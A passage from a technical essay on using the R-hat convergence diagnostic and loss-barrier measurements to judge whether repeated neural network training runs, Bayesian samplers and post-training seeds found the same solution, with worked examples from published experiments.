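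The 1.01 cutoff makes sense only with an effective sample size of about 400. Moins and colleagues calculated how often four fully converged chains would still have a local R-hat above 1.01 at a given $x$. This happens 4% of the time with an effective sample size of 400, but 80% of the time with 50. The number of chains also matters. With 100 chains and the same total of 400, the cutoff that gives a 5% rate of false alarms is 1.144. Anyone applying R-hat to a handful of networks therefore has to work out a cutoff for their number of networks and effective sample size.

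### A yardstick for a finished network

A finished network has one score on a test, so $N = 1$. The sample variance within a run divides by $N - 1$, which is zero here, so computing R-hat requires a substitute for $W$. Several candidates exist, and they measure quite different things.

**Late checkpoints** are the easiest to obtain, because most training programs save them anyway. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used them to judge results from language models with 3 billion weights. It tested whether some early training on an artificial language of nested brackets helps a model learn English. The average gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for three seeds, while the standard deviation across checkpoints was 0.5 points. R-hat for the gain would be about 1. In the same runs, the effect on a grammar test changed sign between seeds, ranging from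 −0.3 to +0.9.

The spread of checkpoints within a run comes from both the jitter of the weights and whatever the network is still learning. Continued learning makes the within-run variance $W$ too large, which hides differences between runs. Splitting each run in half and comparing the halves would expose this learning. A shrinking learning rate instead makes the last checkpoints nearly identical, so $W$ goes towards zero and R-hat becomes huge even if the runs differ by a trivial amount. An R-hat computed from checkpoints therefore depends partly on the learning rate schedule.

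**Samples drawn around the network** come from a sampler such as SGLD, which starts at the trained weights and is usually held near them. Their spread shows how much a behavior changes across nearby weights that fit the data about equally well. It also depends on how much noise the user adds and how tightly the user holds the sampler near its starting point. In a bowl-shaped valley, doubling the variance of the noise roughly doubles $W$. The same networks can pass or fail depending on this setting, so the user has to fix it before looking at the results.

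$W$ would have a clearer meaning if the sampler explored the whole posterior, but the chains may not move far. In *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023) saw R-hat for network outputs settle near 1 while both chains were stuck on the same high-error plateau.

**Late branches** are copies of one run that finish training on different data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion weights at 90% of its training and completed the last 10% three times, each on a separate set of text. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper offers this as a reference point for the variance of its experiments, each of which it ran only once. But the branches share the first 90% of training, so the estimate misses any differences that arise earlier. It belongs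 in the within-run variance $W$ and is a poor guide to the variation between full runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch with eight seeds and found large differences in accuracy, which remained substantial when only the initial weights varied, with the data order fixed.

A very small $W$ also makes R-hat oversensitive. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points across full runs and 0.1 points across late branches, R-hat would be about 5.1, even though few users would care about a difference of half a point.

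**Post-training seeds** can supply the draws in a chain. Developers now build a language model by pretraining it on a large body of text, then adapting it to a task or a style of behavior in a shorter stage called post-training (or often fine-tuning). Pretraining takes much more compute, so it is easier to repeat only the post-training, using several seeds for each pretrained model. Each pretrained model is then treated as a chain, and the networks post-trained from it are the draws. R-hat compares the variation between pretraining runs with the variation between post-training seeds.

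| Stand-in for draws within a run | What $W$ measures | What an R-hat near 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoints | Jitter near the end of training, plus any learning still going on | Runs differ no more than one run does from one checkpoint to the next |
| Samples around the network | Variation among nearby weights with similar loss | Runs differ no more than neighbours within one low-loss region |
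| Late branches | The effect of the last stretch of data | Early training leaves little lasting difference |
| Post-training seeds | The effect of chance in post-training | The choice of pretrained model matters little compared with chance in post-training |

The chains of a working sampler all explore the same target, so R-hat approaches 1 as they get longer. This isn't guaranteed for the networks anywhere in the table. Adding post-training seeds makes the estimate of $s$ more precise, but if pretrained models really differ, R-hat converges to $1/\sqrt{1-s}$ rather than 1.

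### Four pretrained models

Suppose a developer pretrains a model four times, post-trains each copy with four seeds, and measures how often each of the 16 networks ignores an instruction. The average rates for the four pretrained models are 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.31. Their mean is 0.16 and their sample variance is 0.01007, so $B$ is four times the variance, or 0.0403.

If post-training seeds change the rate with a standard deviation of 0.02, then $W$ is 0.0004 and

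$$V = 0.75\times0.0004 + 0.01007 = 0.01037, \qquad \hat R = \sqrt{0.01037/0.0004} \approx 5.1.$$

About 96% of the variance is between pretrained models. The fourth model differs from the others, and changing the post-training seed is unlikely to remove that difference.

If the standard deviation is 0.15, $W$ is 0.0225, $V$ is 0.0269 and R-hat is 1.09. The averages are the same as before, but each is uncertain by about 0.075, so the fourth model's high rate could be due to chance. If the four models were interchangeable and the rates roughly normally distributed, R-hat for 16 networks would be 1.09 or more about one time in five, and would exceed 1.01 about 39% of the time. A cutoff of about 1.27 would give false alarms 5% of the time for this design.

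The experiment was too small for an R-hat of 1.09 to show that the models agree, either. If the developer ran 50 seeds per model and each model's average stayed the same, R-hat would rise to 1.19, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the differences between the averages.

Vehtari and colleagues give an older, simpler estimate of the effective sample size, $MN\,V/B$, which they consider too noisy for ordinary sampling because it ignores correlations inside each chain. Post-training seeds have no order and no such correlations, so the estimate suits this design well. The 16 networks count as about 4 independent ones, one per pretrained model, with the small standard deviation and about 11 with the large one.

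### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used this design on a larger scale. They pretrained small language models on statements about distances, angles and other relations among 5,175 cities, without giving them the coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models on a new kind of angle question. Each fine-tuning question used cities from only one of two regions, the Americas or the rest of the world, and the test questions mixed the two.

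For 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 among fine-tuning runs of the same model. Yang and Park estimated that the pretraining seed accounts for 73.6% of the variance, which corresponds to an R-hat of 1.95. This conversion is exact for any number of seeds because they used the usual analysis-of-variance estimate. The 430 networks give about as much information about mean accuracy as 56 independent ones. Even with unlimited fine-tuning seeds, that number would rise only to about 58, and reaching 400 would take almost 300 pretraining runs.

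They also fine-tuned seven models with 14 seeds each, and the share was 89.9%, for an R-hat of 3.1. They chose those seven to cover the whole range from good to bad, which inflates the differences between models, so a claim about the recipe should use the random sample.

The seven models also show why folding matters for networks. One poor model scored between 0.066 and 0.098 whatever the fine-tuning seed, while another usually scored about 0.13 but reached 0.31 with a lucky seed. A developer would want to know which kind of model they had, but a single averaged $W$ hides the difference.

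An earlier experiment gave the opposite result. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, they recorded whether each network answered correctly and estimated the two variances, subtracting the noise in the run averages as in the formula for $V$.

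For the largest models, the average variance was 0.007 from pretraining and 0.043 from fine-tuning, so pretraining accounted for 14% of the total and R-hat was about 1.08. For the smallest models, pretraining accounted for 32% and R-hat was about 1.21. R-hat was lower for the largest models partly because their pretraining variance was lower, which suggests that they were more consistent from one pretraining run to the next. But their fine-tuning variance was also higher, which would lower R-hat even if the pretrained models were no more alike.

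The two experiments used different models and tasks, but much of the contrast probably comes from what they measured. Zhong and colleagues looked at single answers, and fine-tuning the same large model with a new seed changed the predictions on 8.6% of questions. Most of these changes cancel out over a whole test, so overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2%. Yang and Park measured accuracy over a whole test, using kinds of questions that the models had not seen in fine-tuning. Reporting an R-hat for a training recipe is therefore incomplete without naming the behavior measured.

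Zhong and colleagues also worked out how to add checkpoints as a third source of variation, below pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Each source then has its own variance, so there is no need to choose a single stand-in for $W$.

### Many short chains

Statisticians have also met a version of the one-draw problem. Modern graphics processors can run thousands of chains at once, so each chain needs to contribute only a few draws. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) found in *Nested $\hat R$* that ordinary R-hat works badly with such short chains. On a curved two-dimensional target, 512 chains reached the desired precision after one draw each, but R-hat could remain above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain.

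The reason is that chain means differ for two reasons. Chains may still remember their starting points, which is a failure to converge. But a mean of only a few draws is also noisy, even when the chain has converged perfectly. Margossian and colleagues separate the two by starting a group of $g$ chains from the same point and letting each continue with its own random numbers. Averaging over the group reduces the noise by a factor of $g$ but does nothing to the influence of the shared start. Nested R-hat compares the variance of the group means with the variance inside the groups. With one draw per chain, it tends to

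$$\sqrt{1+\frac1g+\frac{\text{variance due to the starting point}}{\text{variance within a group}}}$$

as the number of groups grows.

Even with perfect convergence, the diagnostic is $\sqrt{1+1/g}$ instead of 1, so the cutoff has to allow for the group size $g$. Margossian and colleagues ran 16 groups of 128 chains with a cutoff of about 1.004.

Post-training runs that start from the same pretrained model with different seeds form such groups, and each run contributes one draw, the finished network. In the example of the four pretrained models, nested R-hat is 5.12 with the small standard deviation and 1.20 with the large one, compared with 5.09 and 1.09 from the ordinary formula. Subtracting $1/g$, where $g$ is the group size, from the square of the nested value gives the square of the ordinary one, so the two versions contain the same information here. They need different cutoffs, however.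 With groups of four, complete agreement would give a nested value of about 1.12, so a cutoff of 1.01 would reject every recipe.

The nested design also makes it clear that R-hat tests whether the shared start still matters, not whether the networks are alike. Yang and Park pretrained models with every combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders. How well a seed had done originally barely predicted how well its initial weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12). Groups sharing initial weights would therefore probably have had similar averages and a low nested R-hat, even though individual networks scored anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.41. Good results seemed to depend on the combination of weights and data order, but with only one run per combination, the experiment can't separate that effect from other noise.

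The number of groups is also a compromise. When 2,048 chains are split into only two groups, the group means can agree by luck early on, and with 1,024 groups each mean is too noisy. Margossian and colleagues recommend between 8 and 256 starting points, one per group, for that number of chains. Most developers would not pay for even eight full pretraining runs.

### Rare failures

R-hat is least useful for failures that almost never happen. Suppose that post-training produces a dangerous network once in 10,000 seeds for three of four pretrained models, and once in 100 seeds for the fourth. If each outcome is coded as 0 or 1, the formula of Moins and colleagues gives an R-hat of 1.004, even with unlimited data. This is below the strict 1.01 cutoff, although the fourth model leads to dangerous networks a hundred times as often as the others.

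The calculation is correct, because less than 1% of the variance in outcomes lies between the models. The rest comes from the difference between the rare dangerous network and the many harmless ones from the same pretrained model. For a rare failure like this, the ratio of the failure rates matters more than the share of variance, and a developer would have to estimate the rate separately for each pretrained model.

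## Comparing weights or comparing behaviour

R-hat is computed from one number per draw, so the analyst has to choose which number to use. For a neural network, the obvious choices are a weight or an output, and these often give opposite results for the same chains. Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago in a much simpler kind of model.

### Label switching

A mixture model describes data from several groups when nobody recorded which observation came from which group. With $K$ groups, the density of an observation $x$ is

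$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f(x \mid \theta_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of observations in group $k$ and $\theta_k$ describes that group. Take the lengths of fish from two equally common species, one averaging 20 cm and the other 30 cm. The model has two unknown averages, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, but nothing in the data determines which species should be number 1. The settings (20, 30) and (30, 20) fit equally well, so the posterior has two identical modes.

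Suppose two chains settle in opposite modes, and within each chain the averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. R-hat for $\theta_1$ is then about 14, which would normally mean the chains had completely failed to converge. But both chains have found the same two species, and R-hat for the fitted density at any given length is about 1.

Sometimes a chain crosses from one mode to the other, and the two components swap parameter values. *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models* (2014) describes this behaviour, which statisticians call label switching. It makes simple averages useless, because in a long run with many switches $\theta_1$ averages 25 cm, which is typical of neither species. But *label.switching* (2015) points out that a chain cannot have converged without label switching, because the full posterior includes every labelling. A chain that gives separate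 estimates for the two species has therefore missed half of the posterior.

The usual remedy is to relabel the draws afterwards, so that number 1 always means the same species. Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015) propose one way to do this in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, but they add that relabelling is unnecessary if the quantities of interest don't depend on the labels. The fitted density is one such quantity. The larger of the two averages is another, and it comes directly from the parameters, so a label-free quantity doesn't have to be a prediction.

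### Interchangeable hidden units

The hidden units in one layer of a network are interchangeable in the same way, but there are far more labellings. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, note that even small Bayesian neural networks easily have more than $10^{200}$ symmetric modes, so no chain will visit them all. Most chains probably never leave the first one they reach. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that with NUTS, a self-tuning version of HMC, the expected number of crossings from one ordering of the hidden units to another was below one for every chain.

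None of those chains had converged by the standard for mixture models. This does not harm predictions, because the usual priors treat all the units in a layer alike, so every relabelled copy of the posterior contains the same functions in the same proportions. A chain that covered one copy properly would give the right distribution of outputs, even if R-hat for its weights were very large.

R-hat for weights can also be far too lenient. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, Matthew Hoffman, who helped to develop NUTS, mentions that it is easy to trick R-hat by randomly shuffling the hidden units after each draw. The shuffle doesn't change the posterior probability, so it is a valid MCMC step, and it mixes the labels completely.

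The two-unit network from the first section shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose one chain is stuck near $(a_1, v_1) = (1, 2)$ and $(a_2, v_2) = (3, -1)$, and another is stuck near $(1, -1)$ and $(3, 2)$. The two chains represent different functions, with outputs at $x = 1$ of about 0.53 and 1.23. With random swapping, $a_1$ is near 1 half of the time and near 3 the other half in both chains, and $v_1$ is likewise split between 2 and −1. Each weight on its own therefore has practically the same distribution in both chains. As a result, R-hat is about 1 for every weight, even in the rank-normalized and local versions, although neither chain ever reaches the other's solution.

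Weights that hardly affect a network's outputs cause a milder version of the same problem. A large network has many of them, and their posterior is close to their prior. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that any two chains will give similar distributions for such weights. An R-hat near 1 for many weights may just show that most of the network's weights have little effect on its outputs.

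### Sampling a modern image classifier

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, carried out the first large test on networks of a practical design. Their main network was a 20-layer image classifier, with 40,960 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ran HMC, computing gradients on the whole training set. Each draw took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's specialized chips. They started three chains from separate random weights, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240.

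The three chains together needed as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. The SGD networks in the same paper trained for 500 epochs each, so the group could have trained about 120,000 of them with the same computation. To get a clean posterior, the group also had to leave out the random changes to training images that practitioners normally use, and replace a common type of layer that makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch.

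Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every weight and for the probability that the network gave each class on each test image. About 91% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities had an R-hat below 1.1, as did 98% of the probabilities from a second network, which classified IMDB film reviews. Most weights also had a small R-hat, but some had a very large one, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions in weight space.

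Participants in the Stan discussion objected that 1.1 is a loose cutoff by current standards. It is somewhat stricter than it looks, because the paper's formula omits the square root and includes a correction for the number of chains. With three chains of 240 draws, 1.1 corresponds to about 1.04 on the scale used in the previous section, which allows about 7% of the variance to lie between chains. That is still looser than the 1.01 cutoff of Vehtari and colleagues. The experiment also used one chain fewer than they recommend and computed R-hat without splitting the chains or ranking the draws.

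The 9% of CIFAR-10 probabilities above the cutoff could mean either that the chains give different predictions for some images or that they are too short to show that their predictions match. If the 240 draws in each chain carried only as much information as about 30 independent ones, roughly 9% of the probabilities would exceed the cutoff by chance even if all three chains had fully converged. The total effective sample size would then be about 90, far below the recommended 400.

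If label switching were the only obstacle, the weights would fail the test and all the predictions would pass. Hoffman, who co-wrote the paper, thought this was not quite what happened. He was not sure anyone had yet drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite-width network. Still, he found the agreement between chains surprisingly good.

### Agreement between chains and agreement between networks

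Sampled networks can make different predictions even when the R-hat for a prediction is exactly 1. Izmailov and colleagues plotted 100 draws from one chain on eight test images. On some images, the probability of the correct class was close to 1 in some draws and close to 0 in others. If a second chain varies in the same way, the within-chain variance is as large as the pooled variance and R-hat is near 1. The chains then give similar estimates of the uncertainty, but someone with a single network from this posterior still has no reason to think that its answer on that image is typical.

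The group also counted how often two sets of averaged predictions had the same top answer. They compared one HMC chain with the other two, and each of the other methods with HMC. The corrupted images are test images with added noise, blur and other damage. SGLD is a sampler that adds noise to small-batch gradient steps.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Agreement, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
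|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |

An HMC chain is more similar to the other chains than the average of 50 trained networks is, and the gap is wider on corrupted images. If the chains represent the posterior, the seed distribution for this recipe differs from it in ways that ordinary test accuracy barely shows. Mingard and colleagues found a match on correctly labelled digits, but only to within a factor of ten, which is a much easier standard to meet.

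Agreement between the chains also drops on corrupted images, from 94% to 86%. Some of the drop probably comes from near-ties, since a tiny shift in the probabilities can change the top answer on a hard image. Near-ties can't explain all of it, because the average difference between the predicted distributions also rises, from 0.074 to 0.133 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The paper's most reassuring numbers, its R-hat values, cover only the ordinary test sets, where the chains agreed most.

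### Right functions in the wrong proportions

A more basic objection is that chains can agree in function space without visiting each solution in proportion to its mass, the total posterior probability in its region. A correct sampler spends more time on functions that occupy more of weight space. Suppose every chain jumps rapidly between large and small regions but stays too long in the small ones. The chains would make the same predictions on average and R-hat for those predictions would be 1, but they would all be wrong in the same way. The large R-hat values for some weights might be a symptom of this problem.

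The general point is right, but rapid jumping is an unlikely cause. HMC accepts and rejects moves by a rule that, in the long run, makes crossings between two regions equally frequent in both directions. In the invented recipe from the second section, the posterior gives solution A a probability of 95% and solution B 5%. If a chain in A has a 1% chance of crossing to B at each step, a chain in B must have a 19% chance of crossing back, since $0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.05 \times 0.19$. A chain that crosses often will therefore soon visit A and B in the right proportions. Izmailov and colleagues also consider it extremely unlikely that their chains jumped between isolated modes. They think each chain moved through one connected region containing networks with quite different predictions.

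Chains that rarely cross between valleys are a more serious problem. In the invented recipe, 90% of random starting weights lead to B. If HMC chains started from the same random weights and fell into the same valleys, three chains would all end up in B with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. They would agree on everything, even though B holds only 5% of the posterior. This is ordinary false convergence, and comparing outputs would not detect it.

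Comparing weights does not help much either. R-hat for the weights will be huge if two chains sit in different relabelled copies of B, even though those copies compute the same function. Shuffling the hidden units brings it down to about 1, but A will still be missing. The sampler needs to mix over weight space with relabelled copies counted as one, and neither R-hat for the weights nor R-hat for behaviour measures that.

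On ordinary test images, the networks sampled by HMC generalized better than a single SGD network, scoring 89.6% against 83.4%. Part of the objection's appeal comes from a belief that they generalized worse, which would be strange if exact Bayesian averaging is the best possible way to learn from data. Much of HMC's lead comes from averaging many networks, since 50 averaged SGD networks scored 88.5%. HMC did badly only on the corrupted images, where it roughly tied with a single SGD network overall, lost to it when the corruption was heavy, and fell well behind the 50 averaged networks.

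Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to work well when the test images come from a different source than the training images, so this weakness alone is not evidence of a broken sampler. Izmailov and colleagues suggest instead that individual HMC draws, which have a higher training loss than SGD solutions, are worse classifiers, and that averaging makes up for this on familiar images but not on damaged ones. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with heavy noise, an SGD network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC draw only about 20%. The group then raised the posterior to the power of 1,000, which concentrates it on low-loss solutions like those that SGD finds, and the gap closed. This result fits their explanation well, but sharpening the posterior would also push a badly mixed chain towards low-loss solutions, so the experiment doesn't rule out a sampling problem.

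### Averages that hide a layer

Comparing weights produces thousands or millions of R-hat values to summarize. Sommer and colleagues show that averaging them is a mistake because it hides differences between layers. They sampled small, fully connected networks on standard regression problems, such as predicting the strength of concrete, with up to 12 chains of up to 8,000 draws each. In a seven-layer network, the chains occupied separate, narrow regions in the first layer, spread out and overlapped in the middle layers, and narrowed again in the last. The group suspects that units in the middle layers can exchange roles more freely than units near the input or output, whose roles are fixed.

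R-hat divides by the within-chain variance, so it falls in the middle layers simply because the weights there vary more within each chain. Suppose the chain means have a standard deviation of 0.1 for every weight in a network, and the draws within a chain have a standard deviation of 0.01 for 100 first-layer weights and 1 for 10,000 weights in deeper layers. R-hat is then about 10 in the first layer and 1.005 in the deeper layers. The average across all weights is 1.09, which passes the old cutoff of 1.1 even though the chains sample separate regions of the first layer's weight space.

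Sommer and colleagues recommend looking at each layer and each chain separately. For a single chain, they apply the splitting method from the previous section, usually with four pieces. Well-performing networks had values near or below 1.1. This version avoids the label problem almost completely, because labels stay consistent within a chain that keeps the same ordering of the hidden units, but it cannot detect a mode the chain never visited.

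The group also follows each chain's predictions as the draws accumulate. After $l$ draws $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(l)}$, they compute

$$\text{LPPD}_l = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\frac1l\sum_{j=1}^{l}p\big(y_i \mid x_i, \theta^{(j)}\big)\right),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and correct answers for $n$ held-out examples. LPPD stands for log posterior predictive density, and it is high when the averaged predictions give the correct answers a high probability. If the latest value differs from the mean of the recent ones by less than a chosen tolerance, the chain can stop. Most chains levelled off after a small number of draws, but at different heights.

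A levelled-off curve isn't enough by itself, because a stuck chain also produces one. In many of the group's networks with ReLU units, a popular type that outputs zero for negative inputs, the chains got stuck almost at once and never left the area where they started. Detecting this failure requires comparing the curve's height with those of other chains or with a simple baseline. The group used a linear model as the baseline and left out any chain that predicted worse.

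### Should the chains agree at all?

Sommer and colleagues argue that function-space checks shouldn't treat disagreement between chains as a fault, as they usually do. Since the modes in the early layers are disconnected, different chains will settle on different functions, and the purpose of running several chains is to visit several of these functions. In their experiments, adding chains improved both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates. Intervals from a few chains contained the true answer less often than their stated rate, and adding chains brought the actual rate close to the stated one. An R-hat cutoff would have rejected some of these well-calibrated collections of chains because their members differed.

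Izmailov and colleagues saw much less benefit from extra chains. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. Network size may explain part of the difference. Hoffman expects small networks to be harder to sample than large ones, because a large network has so many ways to fit the data that its good solutions tend to be connected.

The argument for letting chains disagree is convincing for someone who wants to average many networks, but weaker as an account of the posterior. If each chain is confined to one mode, the number of chains in each mode depends on where they started, and pooling them gives every chain equal weight regardless of how much of the posterior its mode contains. Someone who will use just one network needs to know whether another run might have behaved differently, and disagreement between chains shows that it might have.

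### Outputs that pass and weights that do not

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) got different results from the two kinds of check in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They designed priors that push most weights towards zero, so that the network relies on few of them, and sampled small networks with NUTS. For the network outputs, the highest R-hat was 1.009 or less in 11 of 12 combinations of prior and sample size, and 1.021 in the other.

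The weight-level checks looked worse for the new priors. One of them counts divergences, which are warnings that the simulated path has gone numerically wrong, often because the posterior bends too sharply. With 100 training examples, the number of divergences was 59% of the number of draws per chain for one of the new priors, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary Gaussian prior. The highest R-hat for the outputs was 1.005 with the new prior and 1.001 with the Gaussian, so both would have passed the strict cutoff easily.

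Arnstad and colleagues tried smaller steps and other settings, which generally improved the convergence checks on the weights but hardly changed the predictions. They attribute the poor convergence to symmetries, multiple modes and the awkward shape of the posterior, and treat it as a general difficulty of sampling such networks. That is reasonable for claims about predictions, but the paper also claims that networks with the new priors use fewer effective weights and tolerate having weights removed. Stable predictions do little to support these claims about the inside of the network. R-hat for the effective number of weights would be a better test, since that number does not depend on the order of the hidden units.

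The standard checks have no accepted replacement yet. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that sampling has become practical for networks with millions of weights and now takes about as much computation as the training that supplies its starting points. But they describe evaluating convergence as an open problem. In their view, checks on weights are uninformative because of the symmetries, and checks on functions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike. They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for such networks with a realistic amount of computation.

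### What an auditor should compare

To check whether several runs of a recipe found the same solution, an auditor should start with quantities that do not depend on the order of the hidden units, such as the outputs, the training loss and the effective number of weights. Raw weights do depend on that order, so the hidden units of one network must be matched to those of another before their weights are compared.

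A score for a whole test doesn't depend on how the hidden units are labelled, but it is often too coarse. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) describes four chains that started from four separately trained networks, each in a different mode. It compares the chains on the estimated noise in the data and the error on the test set. For the smaller of two networks, nearly every sampler reached an R-hat of at most 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. For the larger network, one sampler had an R-hat of at most 1.04 but an effective sample size of only 70 to 170, and the paper does not claim full convergence there. Two networks can have the same test error and make their mistakes on different examples, so even the smaller network's results don't show whether the chains found the same function. The choice of score also matters. In experiments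 by Sommer and colleagues, R-hat for the test error was fairly close to 1.1, but R-hat for the log-likelihood, which also depends on how confident the predictions are, was often considerably worse.

Comparing individual predictions gives more detail, and comparing combinations of predictions gives still more. *Improved Analysis for Hessian-free High-resolution Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) treats 64 predicted probabilities as a single point in 64 dimensions, then compares the resulting clouds of points at 512 quantiles along each of 96 fixed directions. Because a direction can combine several predictions, this method can also detect whether the clouds differ in which mistakes occur together.

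The choice of inputs matters at least as much as the choice of score. Suppose two networks behave identically except on one kind of harmful request, which the first obeys 90% of the time and the second 10%. If such requests make up one in a thousand test items, the networks' average scores differ by 0.0008. With a within-run standard deviation of 0.005, R-hat for the average is about 1.006, so we would judge the networks equivalent. On the harmful requests alone, with a within-run standard deviation of 0.05, R-hat is about 11.

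An auditor has to include inputs on which the plausible solutions would do different things, and adding more ordinary test items would not help. The game-playing agent, for example, learned to go right when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. It behaves just like a coin-seeking agent on every level with the coin at the right-hand end. A training recipe could produce the two kinds of agent in any proportion, and R-hat on those levels would still be 1. To detect the difference, the auditor has to include levels with the coin somewhere else.

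Nobody can list all such inputs in advance, but the auditor can search a large and varied pool for the inputs on which existing runs disagree most. Some of these will be false alarms. If each input is tested at a 5% error rate, about 500 out of 10,000 would stand out even if all the runs were equivalent. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison on the selected inputs with fresh runs. If the disagreement persists, it is real. If the search finds nothing, the runs may still differ on a kind of input that the pool did not contain.

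## Loss barriers between trained networks

Comparing two networks' outputs shows whether they behave differently, but not whether they belong to separate modes. Running a sampler seldom settles this either, because a chain that stays in one region may not have had enough time to leave. A more direct test for two trained networks is to compute the loss at weights between theirs. If the loss rises on the way from one network to the other, there is a loss barrier between them.

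### Measuring a barrier

The usual test follows a straight line through weight space. Let $\ell(w)$ be the average loss per example at weights $w$. The barrier between networks $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\ell\big((1-\alpha)w_A+\alpha w_B\big)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(w_A)-\alpha\,\ell(w_B)\Big].$$

To measure the loss barrier between two trained networks, one blends their weights in some proportion $\alpha$, computes the blended network's loss on the data, and subtracts the average of the two networks' own losses, weighted in the same proportion. The barrier is the largest difference found over a range of proportions. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used 30 evenly spaced proportions and measured the error rate instead of the loss. They counted two networks as connected if the error rose by less than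 2 percentage points.

The two-unit network from the first section shows that a barrier between two solutions does not prove that they compute different functions. Its two relabelled copies compute the same function. If they give the correct answer at $x = 1$, the squared error is zero at both ends of the line between them and about 0.19 in the middle.

### Going around

A barrier on the straight line between two networks also doesn't show whether a low-loss path goes around it. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random initial weights. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. For two newer designs it reached 80% and 66%.

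They then looked for a curved path with one adjustable bend $\theta$, such as

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,w_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,w_B .$$

At each step, the program picks a random position $t$ between 0 and 1, computes the loss of the network at $\phi(t)$, and adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce that loss. The endpoints stay fixed. After this training, the loss and the test error were nearly constant along the whole curve.

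Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths with a technique from chemistry. Their program, AutoNEB, places a few points on the straight line between two networks and treats them as if joined by springs. It moves each point downhill at right angles to the path and adds points wherever the loss is still too high. According to the survey *Model Merging* (2026), the resulting paths are essentially flat in both training and test loss.

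These paths connect networks that compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network further along the curve. When that network was at least about 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as an average of the two independently trained endpoints, so the networks on the path must have made different mistakes. More than one path can also join the same endpoints. Two searches between endpoints 50 units apart found paths whose bends were 29.6 units apart.

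Such results have encouraged the view that there is only one big low-loss valley. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, suggest that a low-loss path may always exist between networks trained by SGD, whatever their seeds or training settings. Their method moves one network towards the other a few layers at a time instead of fitting a curve between them.

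*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) extended this method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise, and a contrastive model, which matches photographs with captions. The program moves some layers a small step towards the destination, rescales the weights to keep their usual spread, and retrains until the loss is low again. Repeating this 16,400 times for the diffusion model took 59 hours on one graphics processor.

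On the contrastive model, the training loss never exceeded 0.09 along the new path, but it reached 6.69 on the path that AutoNEB found. Someone with only AutoNEB would have concluded that a barrier separated the two networks. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of a barrier, especially since the space of possible paths is far too large to search completely. Yao and colleagues also report that the published code for Garipov and colleagues' curve-finding method contains an error and that the procedure doesn't always give a valid low-loss path.

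The evidence for the new models is thin because each was tested with only one pair of seeds. The diffusion path also stops slightly short of the second network, and the loss rises to 0.038 on the straight segment that covers the remaining distance, compared with at most 0.034 before it. More importantly, networks in the middle of that path generally produced worse images than the endpoints, even though their training loss was almost the same.

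### When the outcome is fixed

Straight-line barriers are more useful for finding when in training a run's final region is determined. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each with its own data order and random changes to the images. They measured the barrier between the two finished networks. If it is near zero, the randomness after step $k$ does not affect which region the run ends in.

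With $k = 0$, the copies share their initial weights but nothing else. In every case except a very small network for handwritten digits, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies separated a little later:

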